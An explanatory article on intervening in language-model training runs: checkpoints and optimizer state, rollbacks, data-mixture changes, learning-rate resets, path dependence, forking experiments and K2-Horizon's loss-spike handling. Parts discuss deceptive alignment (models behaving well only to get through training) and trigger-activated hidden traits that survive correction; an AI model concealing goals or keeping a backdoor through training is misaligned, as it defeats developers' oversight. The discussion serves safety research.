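# Changing a Training Run Partway Through: Rollback, New Data, Learning-Rate Resets and Continued Pretraining

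## What can be changed partway through a training run

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these by running the network over a very large body of text and changing the weights slightly after each portion. A training run can last for months, and engineers can change it before it ends. They can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, change the text it trains on, or raise the learning rate again after it has fallen. They can also take a model that already works and train it further on chosen material. They usually do these things because the run has become unstable or the model is weak at something, such as mathematics. People who work on AI safety also want to correct unwanted traits that a model may pick up, such as a hidden response to a code phrase, without the expense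 of starting again.

How much a change partway through training can achieve depends on how much the finished model retains of what it learned earlier, and on whether the change removes an unwanted trait or only suppresses it. Making either point precise requires knowing what a training run consists of and what developers save when they save a model.

### Next-token training and the stages of a run

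Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. Instead of the loss, researchers often quote perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 25 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

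The computer then works out the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. It moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far the weight moves. A step is one adjustment of all the weights using one batch of text.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a recent training run in unusual detail. The largest of its six models has about 375 billion weights, and each pretraining step used a batch of about 34 million tokens. Pretraining, which gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing, lasted 450,000 steps, or 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training followed, on about 1.9 trillion tokens. It kept the same next-token objective but used more carefully chosen data: long documents, reasoning, code, and records of AI agents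 at work. Post-training came last and combined reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a verifier scores the results, with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.

Other developers divide training differently. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that "mid-training" refers to a phase for multilingual and long-context data in one model family, and to learning-rate decay and data mixing in another. The shared meaning is a stage between general pretraining and post-training that uses more selective data and usually a falling learning rate.

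### The training state

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, from which training can resume. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps and kept roughly one per 5,000 steps for the long term. The weights are enough to run the model, but to continue training as if it had never stopped, you need the full training state. This is everything that determines the next update: the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data, and the state of the random-number generator.

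The running averages belong to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Many language-model developers use Adam, or a close variant called AdamW, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced in its original form. For a single weight θ with gradient gₜ at step t, Adam computes

mₜ = β₁ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) · gₜ

vₜ = β₂ · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

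θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the third line corrects for that. With the default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m reflects roughly the last ten gradients and v roughly the last thousand. The K2 Team set β₂ to 0.95, so v reflects roughly the last twenty.

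The ratio of m̂ to √v̂ matters for resuming because it determines how far each weight moves. If successive gradients agree, the ratio is close to plus or minus one and the weight moves by about α. If they mostly cancel, it moves much less. For example, a weight's gradients might have an average of 0.1 and a typical size of 1, so the noise is much larger than the signal. In a run that is well under way, averaging cancels most of the noise, and a typical update is about a quarter of α. If the run is resumed from the weights alone, with the averages and the step counter starting from zero, then at the first step m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g. The weight therefore moves by a full α, in a direction that depends on one batch and is little better than random.

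Zeroing the averages without resetting the step counter causes a different problem. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) analyses this case for weights newly added to a network that is already far into training. By then the correction in the third line has no effect, and the first update is α · (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), or about 3.2α at the default settings. If the next gradients agree with the first, the update grows to about 6.6α around the twelfth step. With β₂ at 0.95 the first update is only 0.45α, so the risk of oversized updates depends a good deal on the settings. Developers usually guard against it with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero while the averages build up.

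One reason to drop the optimizer's running averages is that they take up twice as much space as the weights. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the model in its usual 16-bit form. The published weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, so by that ratio a full checkpoint would take up more than five terabytes. People who download a model to train it further normally get only the weights.

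Restoring only part of the training state can measurably worsen the result. Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, repeatedly interrupted the fine-tuning of a small GPT-2-style model. When the optimizer's averages and the schedule position were restored after every pause, the run ended at a perplexity of 24.863, exactly that of a run without pauses. A pause performs no update, so if the inputs to the next update are unchanged, the update is too. When the averages were zeroed at each of many short pauses, with a warm-up after each, the final perplexity was 25.609. In a companion test on image classification, the software drew up a new data order after every pause, and accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 88.1% without interruptions. Mitra attributes the shortfall to data order, which is why the position in the data belongs in the training state.

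Keeping the optimizer's averages is not always better. In a small diagnostic in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a continuation that kept its optimizer state did worse over 2,500 steps than one that reset it. The continuation that reset it also received a new learning-rate schedule with its own warm-up, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the averages. *SPAM* (2025) proposes clearing the averages at regular intervals because a single abnormally large gradient keeps affecting them for many steps. At the default settings, a gradient a hundred times the usual size raises v to about eleven times its usual value. Once the large gradient has faded from m, updates to that weight stay below a third of their normal size for hundreds of steps. If a developer changes the data and discards the averages at the same time, any effect could come from either change.

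### Four ways to intervene

When a run crashes or its loss jumps, engineers can resume from the latest checkpoint, which is a restart, or from an earlier one, which is a rollback. A rollback removes everything the model learned after that checkpoint, good and bad, with a certainty no other intervention offers. But it cannot remove a trait the model acquired before the oldest checkpoint still saved. If engineers restore the full state and feed in the same data in the same order, the new steps will roughly repeat the old ones. To get a different outcome, something else has to differ, whether the data, the settings or just small numerical differences in how the hardware adds numbers.

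Developers can change the data mixture, which is the share of training text drawn from each source, without altering the existing weights. The new mixture affects only later updates. The K2 Team changed it after 210,000 steps, raising the share of web text and replacing some source code with worked reasoning about code. Developers who worry that the model will forget its earlier material can keep some of it in the mixture, a practice known as replay. Tu and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, where new datasets made up 30% of the mixture and the default pretraining blend made up the other 70%.

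A learning-rate reset, or re-warming, raises the learning rate again after it has fallen or after a stage has ended. Many schedules raise the rate to a peak and then lower it for the rest of the run, so by the end each step is small and new data has little effect on the model. Raising the rate again lets new data change the model more, but may also disrupt what it learned from the old data. Experiments are needed to measure this tradeoff. When the K2 Team switched data mixtures, it also discarded the optimizer's averages and raised the learning rate from near zero to its previous peak over 1,000 steps. Because these three changes happened together, their effects can't be separated using the logs of that run.

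Targeted continued pretraining is further next-token training of an existing model on text chosen for a purpose. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, observes that it looks much like mid-training in practice and that writers use the terms inconsistently. Mid-training usually means a planned stage of the original run, while continued pretraining usually starts from a released model, often somebody else's. Wolfe's example is Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor built by training Kimi-K2.5 further on mostly code, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues distinguish the two by continuity, saying that mid-training inherits the run's learning-rate dynamics and deliberately keeps some of its data, while continued pretraining doesn't have to do either and may weaken the model's general ability.

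To isolate the effect of any of these interventions, a researcher needs a fork, meaning two or more continuations from the same checkpoint that differ in one chosen respect. Without a fork, a before-and-after comparison also includes changes that the extra training would have caused without the intervention.

### Path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which a trained model's properties depend on the order and accidents of training as well as on the total data. To test the effect of order, a researcher could split a fixed set of training examples into halves A and B and train two copies of a model from the same starting weights, one on A and then B, the other on B and then A, with the same settings and number of steps. If the finished models behave differently, the order of the data affected the outcome.

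*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) compares both orders of two data sources in fine-tuning, using identical examples, budgets and random seeds. For one pair of sources, training on a particular source last raised accuracy on a target task by 7.75 percentage points over shuffling the two together. With three seeds per order, the experiment could not detect effects much below two points, and the paper counts such cases as unresolved, not as evidence that order doesn't matter.

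The order of two batches, A and B, affects the final weights because the step on the first batch changes the gradient of the second. Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η, and g_A and g_B are the batches' gradients at the starting weights. A step on A moves the weights by −η·g_A. B's gradient is then roughly g_B − η·H_B·g_A, where H_B, the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss, describes how B's gradient changes with the weights. The two orders therefore give weights that differ by about η²·(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B). Since η is small, swapping two batches once hardly matters. But *The Order Is The Message* (2026), which studies this interaction between batches, points out that such terms add up when they keep the same direction over many steps.

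Path dependence entered the debate about AI alignment in 2022. In August, Evan Hubinger published a talk contrasting high and low path dependence, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and in September he and Vivek Hebbar published a piece devoted to the idea, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. Hubinger was asking whether training would produce models that behave well only to get through training with other goals intact. Under high path dependence, different runs can end in very different models, so predicting the result requires following what the model learns first and what that makes easier to learn next. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on much the same simple solution whatever happened early on.

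Hubinger had evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes handled new kinds of examples quite differently, which suggests that the path matters. But small networks trained on arithmetic can perform poorly for a long time and then learn the exact algorithm, which is called grokking, and the earlier poor performance doesn't seem to affect the result. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, while Joe Carlsmith, reviewing the question in *Scheming AIs* (2023), guessed that the path does matter, though neither treated the question as settled.

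Hebbar and Hubinger argued that if path dependence is high, a check halfway through the run predicts the final model fairly well and an early correction can have a large effect. If it is low, later training may erase both the fault and the fix. They also raised the possibility that a correction made midway builds "shallow patches" that are separate from the model's main mechanisms and vanish in later stages. They noted that the term "path dependence" covers both whether the middle of a run predicts its end and whether one run predicts another, and they left open whether these two properties are correlated.

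Readers of their post disagreed about what should count as path dependence. One described a toy network in which a penalty on large weights, applied for about the first 100 steps and then dropped, continued to affect the network's decisions for at least 5,000 more. Another agreed that a deliberate intervention could do this but would not call it path dependence, because ordinary runs never take that route. The broader definition is more useful here because someone planning an intervention is concerned with the effects of deliberate changes. A third reader, Robert Kirk, argued that path dependence is a property of particular training processes, not of machine learning in general, and Hubinger agreed.

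### Removal and suppression

When later training corrects an unwanted trait and ordinary tests no longer detect it, the trait may have been removed or only suppressed. It has been removed if the corrected model matches, on every test applied, a model that never had the trait. It has been suppressed if it is absent on ordinary tests but returns under certain prompts, comes back faster with retraining than it would develop in a model that never had it, or can still be found inside the model. Three kinds of test can help distinguish removal from suppression.

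The simplest method is to prompt the model in ways that resemble the original training context, with the same format, language and topic. Some traits appear only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called a trigger, and a tester who knows the trigger should try it.

Relearning speed is a subtler measure. Researchers train the corrected model on some of the original data and record how long the trait takes to return. They also train a control that never had the trait on the same data. The corrected model's relearning savings are how much faster it picks up the trait than the control does. The control should have had the same earlier training apart from the trait, because otherwise the savings may only show that the corrected model is the better learner.

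The last test uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt. If a probe can detect the trigger from the activations, and the same kind of probe fails on the control, something has survived the correction. But a probe can also detect information that the network never uses, so a positive result needs supporting evidence from the model's behaviour.

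A clear difference from a good control on any of these tests is evidence of suppression, but passing all of them does not prove absence. Testers try a limited number of prompts, the speed of relearning depends on the data and learning rate they choose, and a simple probe misses what the network stores in a complicated form. Kirk made the general point in his comment on path dependence that it is very hard to prove that two models are equivalent on basically all inputs.

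### A model with two weights

A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how the effect of earlier data can survive a later correction. Both weights start at zero, and the model trains on data A, with loss ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)², until both equal 1. It then trains on data B, the correction, with loss ½w₁². The gradient of B's loss is w₁ for the first weight and zero for the second, so gradient descent on B leaves w₂ at 1.

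Under plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, each step on B multiplies w₁ by 0.9. After 20 steps, 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of A's effect on w₁ remains. At a learning rate of 0.01, 82% remains after 20 steps, and reaching 12% takes about 210. A correction therefore has less effect per step if it arrives when the learning rate is already low. The second weight stays at 1 at either learning rate, however many steps are taken, because nothing in B acts on it.

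Reversing the order gives a different model, but only the first weight differs. If B comes first, there is nothing for it to correct, and A then takes both weights to 1.

Suppose w₁ governs behaviour on ordinary prompts and w₂ governs behaviour on prompts with a trigger. After the correction at the higher learning rate, the model shows only an eighth of the original trait on ordinary prompts but all of it on prompts with the trigger. A probe that reads w₂ detects the trait immediately, but relearning speed is weaker evidence. When trained on A again at a learning rate of 0.1, the corrected model takes 18 steps to bring A's loss below 0.01, while a control that starts from zero takes 22. This difference is small given that half of the trait is fully intact, and a tester with noisy measurements could easily miss it.

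The example is simplified. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so w₁ would at first fall by a roughly constant amount per step instead of a constant fraction. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even if the data have no effect on it. At the peak learning rate and decay setting in *K2-Horizon*, a weight with no gradient would fall to about 9% of its value over the 240,000 steps of the second pretraining phase. Over the last three stages of mid-training, which run for 24,500 steps at a tenth of that learning rate, it would lose only about 2.5%. Weight decay therefore erases unused weights eventually, but it has very little effect in the late stages, when many corrections are made.

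The larger omission in the two-weight example is that real networks do not keep traits in separate weights. Training on almost any text produces some gradient on a large share of the weights, and a trait is more likely to lie in a combination of many weights than in any single one. The same arithmetic applies to combinations. If moving the weights in some direction does not change the loss on the new data, the gradient of that loss will not move the model in that direction. The example cannot show how often an unwanted trait lies in such a direction, or how much ordinary later training weakens it by accident.

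## Repeated and forked runs: when does the outcome become settled?

Every training run is partly random, because the weights start at random values, the software shuffles the data, and the hardware rounds sums slightly differently each time. If this randomness stops mattering after some step, the outcome is settled, and any ordinary continuation would end in much the same place. Researchers look for that step by forking a run at many checkpoints and checking when the continuations no longer diverge. If a developer rolls back to a checkpoint after that step, reshuffling the data and training again will produce much the same model.

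### Forking image classifiers

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) ran this test on image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the same images and settings, varying only the order of the images and the random alterations applied to them.

To compare the finished copies, they treated each set of weights as a point in space and followed the straight line from one to the other. If the copies have weights W₁ and W₂, each point on the line is itself a network, with weights

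αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where α runs from 0 to 1.

They measured the share of images misclassified at 30 values of α. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is near zero, and Frankle and colleagues counted any barrier below two percentage points as near zero. If both copies misclassify 8% of images and the worst network between them misclassifies 9%, the barrier is one point and the copies lie in the same low-error region. If the worst network instead misclassifies 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, the copies have ended in separate regions.

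When the network was copied before any training, only LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, passed. For every larger network, the error between the copies rose to the level of guessing, even though both copies started from identical weights. The barrier shrank as k increased, and every network passed well before the end of training.

| Network | Images | Full network stable from | Heavily pruned network stable from |
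|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | the start |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

These figures are for error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step tested.

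Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern by itself. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training every pair of copies for a full-length run with the learning-rate schedule restarted. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. This is weak evidence about re-warming, though, because the learning rate had not yet fallen from its initial value at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

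A more serious limit for anyone planning an intervention is that both copies saw the same images, so the experiment shows only when a network stops being sensitive to shuffling. Changing the data mixture pushes the weights in a consistent direction for thousands of steps, and a network that is no longer sensitive to shuffling may still respond strongly to that.

### Rewinding pruned networks

Frankle and colleagues developed the test to explain a puzzle about pruning, the deletion of weights a network doesn't need. Researchers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights and, after some further training, lose no accuracy, but training such a sparse network from scratch usually gives worse results. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Michael Carbin had proposed earlier, holds that a randomly initialized network already contains a sparse subnetwork that could reach full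 accuracy if trained alone. To find this subnetwork, Frankle and Carbin trained the full network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained again.

Rewinding the surviving weights to their values at step 0 worked for small networks but failed for larger ones. A ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights left reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the full network and 88.6% for one with randomly chosen weights removed. When the researchers instead rewound the surviving weights to their values at about step 500, the sparse network matched the full one. It also became stable to shuffling at about that step. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 showed the same pattern, with rewinding points about 5% and 4% of the way into training.

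The first few hundred steps had therefore given the surviving weights something that their random starting values lacked. The experiment shows only that stability and higher accuracy appear together, so it is less clear whether stability causes the higher accuracy. Rewinding also differs slightly from a rollback, because the list of weights to delete comes from the finished run and carries some information from the discarded training back to step 500.

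### Language models settle less neatly

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from training. They made two copies of a network, slightly disturbed the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. In a ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between the two copies by the end. Disturbances of the same size had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and only very large ones had any effect halfway through.

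Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and a straight line between their weights could then cross a barrier caused only by the ordering. Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons to align the networks as closely as they could, and the barriers did not shrink. Better alignment methods might shrink them, but the result suggests that the copies had learned different functions.

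More pretraining did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, both about whether one text answers or implies another, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability when the OLMo language model was fine-tuned on mathematics problems. These experiments disturbed fine-tuning, so they do not show when the outcome of pretraining becomes settled, but they are reason enough not to apply the 3% or 20% figures to a language model.

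*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared the predictions, throughout pretraining, of models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. The models grew more alike between steps 16 and 256, then sharply less alike until about step 2,000, and then slowly more alike again, with larger models converging faster. Each model kept getting better at predicting text even while the models diverged. A fork that looks settled at step 256 would therefore be a poor guide to step 2,000.

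A low loss barrier between two networks also doesn't prove that they are the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that networks with no barrier between them may still use different mechanisms. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the forking experiment with a ResNet-110. When the runs forked late, the loss was nearly flat along the line between the two networks, but the curvature of the loss still varied, so even connected networks can be in distinguishable parts of the loss landscape.

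### Equal test scores, different generalizations

Barriers concern weights, but developers care more about behaviour. The clearest behavioural demonstration is in McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence implies another. Every run used the same pretrained weights and the same examples, but the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT varied. This was in effect a 100-way fork from a finished checkpoint.

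The runs performed almost identically on ordinary test questions, with accuracies from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, any two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a dataset designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object change places, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The runs' accuracies on these questions ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

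The MNLI training examples evidently did not determine whether a model would use the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues suggested that training has many equally good endpoints and that chance determines which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and others that connects shortcut use to the barriers. Sorting the 100 models by whether they used the shortcut gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by mode connectivity.

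Small differences between runs need more caution, because a finite test set adds noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was only 0.21. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation came from real differences between the runs. Test-set noise of this size could explain much of a one-point spread on MNLI, but not a 66-point spread on HANS.

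Whole pretraining runs show a similar contrast. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run had a different seed, which set both the initial weights and the order of the data. Average accuracy was similar across runs of the same size, except for two runs at 410 million weights whose loss suddenly spiked.

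Agreement on individual answers was much lower. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of answers on which two models agree and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 from roughly step 10,000 to the end. On four-option questions with chance agreement of 25%, this means two models chose the same option about 62% of the time. Kappa was higher at step 1,000, about 0.7, probably because all the models began by choosing the same wrong default answers.

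In their data, statistics of the weights, such as average size and spread, distinguished the two failing runs from the others long before the failing runs' scores fell. But predictions of final performance based on these statistics were not reliable until step 120,000 of 143,000, too late to save much by stopping a bad run.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that safety behaviour varies in the same way. They took billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and gave two copies of each model the same safety training in different orders. They recorded how often each copy failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts. The correlation in failure rates was 0.984 between two copies of the same pretrained model and 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data with different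 seeds. Changing the dataset as well lowered it only to 0.779.

The choice of data had more effect on how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variance. So a developer who improves the data may lower the failure rate without being able to predict which prompts will still cause failures. Fixing the seed would not help either. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed on their own hardware, and the resulting models agreed with each other barely more than models with different seeds did. Tiny numerical differences seem to have been enough to make the runs diverge, which is consistent with the experiments in which Kwok and colleagues disturbed a single weight.

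Post-training can create a pattern that was not there before and still create nearly the same one each time it starts from the same base model. The high correlation between copies of one pretrained model is therefore not enough to show that pretraining settles such patterns and safety training changes little. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied another trait, tracking how readily models give in to a user's pressure and which questions make them do so. In OLMo-3 7B, one measure of deference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps once instruction data entered mid-training. However, the questions that produced deference at that stage were still very different from those that did so in the finished model, and that pattern took shape mainly in post-training.

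### Changing the order on purpose

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) chose the order of the data deliberately instead of letting a random seed set it, and kept the text itself fixed. They cut a large corpus into pieces of 2,048 tokens and sorted them in three ways: by the age at which people usually learn the words, by how common the words are, and by how varied the verbs are. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens in each of these orders and in random order. They also compared random order with the verb ordering at one billion weights.

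The effects depended on the sort order and the test. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on a test of questions that move the object to the front, such as "What did she read?" That figure is an average over model sizes up to 410 million weights. Most of the gain came from the smallest models, and there was none at 410 million. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy by about 14 points on a test of phrases like "at most" and "at least". Sorting by age of learning had no consistent effect on the grammar tests.

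The cause of these differences is unclear. Sorting by a property of the words also sorts by source, so the frequency ordering put much of the code early and much of the general web text late. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb ordering, much of its accuracy advantage disappeared, which shows that direction matters, but this also reversed the order of the sources. They trained extra seeds only for the two smallest sizes, and individual abilities vary enough between seeds that a gap of a few points in a larger model could be due to chance. The orderings left the broad sequence of learning phases unchanged and mainly altered how long the models spent in each.

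In *The Order Is The Message*, Jordan LeDoux reports a far larger effect in small networks trained on arithmetic with remainders. The training set contained 0.3% of all possible problems. When the problems were reshuffled on every pass, the network got 0.30% of test problems right after 5,000 passes. It reached 99.5% within 659 passes when the order stayed the same, even when that order came from a random shuffle. The experiment shows, on one artificial task, that order alone can decide whether a network generalizes. Language-model pretraining offers much less opportunity for this, since the model sees most of the text only once or a few times and no order repeats for hundreds of passes.

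### Reading the training order from a finished model

The order of training data can leave a trace in a model even when it has no visible effect on behaviour. Language models assign slightly higher probabilities to text from late in training, while earlier text leaves a fainter mark, like the erased writing on a palimpsest, a manuscript that has been written over. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to test whether one model derives from another.

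The test measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of a sample of the original training examples, then computes the rank correlation between those probabilities and the order in which the examples appeared. Because the developer shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated model should show no correlation beyond chance. Subtracting an independent model's scores removes the effect of some texts being easier to predict.

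The correlations were tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but large samples make tiny correlations detectable. With a million examples, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, the probability of getting a result that strong by chance was about one in a hundred million or lower. They could still detect the order of the first pass through the data in an OLMo model that had since been trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

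Training order is also visible in a model's activations. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each teaching facts about a different set of people under invented names. A probe could tell names from the first stage apart from names from the last with over 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. After they trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. They suggest that gradient descent has no pressure to remove a distinction that doesn't affect the loss, which is also what happens with the second weight in the two-weight model.

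The record was much weaker for individual examples. When each person appeared in both stages of a two-stage run but with different questions, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that weak signal. The experiments fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights on simple artificial facts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a model to report a name's stage, and it was about 80% accurate on new names, but they found no evidence that a model uses this information without such training.

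Training text can leave a detectable trace in a model even after its effect on the model's behaviour has faded. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 210 billion tokens and inserted material for ten experiments at once. They marked some of the text with slight numerical noise and could still detect the marks afterwards, more easily for text from late in the run. They also inserted benchmark questions with their answers. Repeating a question four times raised accuracy by only about one percentage point at the end of training, while repeating it 144 times raised accuracy by 19 points.

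### From varying outcomes to lasting traits

These results do not show that a harmful trait acquired early will survive correction, because each is compatible with a trait that vanishes completely. Suppose half of all runs acquire a trait by chance, and a hundred steps of corrective training always remove it. If the trait appears on only one prompt in ten thousand, it can change a run's average score by at most 0.01 percentage points, so average scores would be nearly the same across runs. The runs would still differ in whether they had the trait before correction, and a statistical test could still recover the order of their data. Conversely, if every run acquired a trait and no correction removed it, the trait would be completely persistent but would not vary between seeds.

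To test whether a trait persists, a researcher needs a fork in which only one branch acquires it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe how to create one from an ordinary pretraining run. They restore a checkpoint with its optimizer averages, edit the relevant documents in the next portion of data, retrain on that portion and compare the result with the original. In one case they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions, to see how much gender bias such text causes. They compare the models immediately after the edited data, so the comparison measures how a model acquires a behaviour. To find out whether the behaviour lasts, a researcher would have to continue training both branches on identical later data, including the correction, before comparing them.

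Comparing one edited branch with one unedited branch would rarely be enough to show the effect of an edit. If two unedited continuations with different data shuffles can differ by 20 points on a test of generalization, a 10-point gap between the edited and unedited branches may have nothing to do with the edit. The researcher needs several continuations of each kind to learn how much they differ by chance.

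## Rolling back checkpoints: the K2-Horizon training runs

Developers of large models rarely plan forks, but they create one whenever a run fails and they resume it from a saved checkpoint. The logs in *K2-Horizon* include dozens of continuations from the same few checkpoints, so they give some idea of what a rollback changes and what its drawbacks are. The usual reason for a rollback was a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss during an otherwise smooth decline.

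### Loss spikes

The loss varies a little at every step because each batch contains different text, so the K2 Team needed a rule for what counts as a spike. They compared the loss yₜ at step t with mₜ, the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run, and divided the difference by a measure of ordinary variation:

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 · MADₜ)

MADₜ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between the losses in the window and the rolling median. If the noise is normally distributed, multiplying MADₜ by 1.4826 gives an estimate of its standard deviation. Medians are useful here because a few very large losses hardly change them. A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

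One small spike in the 375B model raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z of about 15. One unit of z was therefore a change in loss of about 0.012, and a loss of about 0.95 would have counted as a spike. Training continued unaffected. A much larger spike began at step 84,114, when the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The loss still hadn't returned to normal when that branch ended, 433 steps after the spike began. The run resumed from step 82,001, and the second pass over the same steps shows no spike.

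One possible cause is a learning rate too high for the local curvature of the loss. If a weight is a distance x from the bottom of a valley with curvature c, a gradient step at learning rate η takes it to (1 − ηc)·x. When ηc is greater than 2, the weight lands further away on the opposite side, and the next step takes it further still. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights whose product must match a target. The overshooting moves the weights along the valley until they reach a part with lower curvature, where the loss falls again without intervention. With η at 0.95, the loss rose tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settled where the curvature was 2.01, just below the limit of 2/0.95, or 2.11.

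It is an open question whether spikes in large runs work this way, and developers have found several other causes. Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *COPUS*, saw spikes when they increased the batch size partway through training. The learning rate rose with the batch size, but Adam's average of squared gradients still reflected the earlier, smaller batches, so the updates were too large for a few steps. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most of its spikes to insufficient numerical precision and to extreme activation values in a few layers.

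### The monitor, restarts and rollbacks

Every 30 minutes, the K2 Team's monitoring program read the last 35 minutes of losses and checked for ten consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2. If it found them, it relaunched the run from the last regular checkpoint, saved every 250 steps, at or before the first of those steps. A looser test, with five steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only alerted the engineers.

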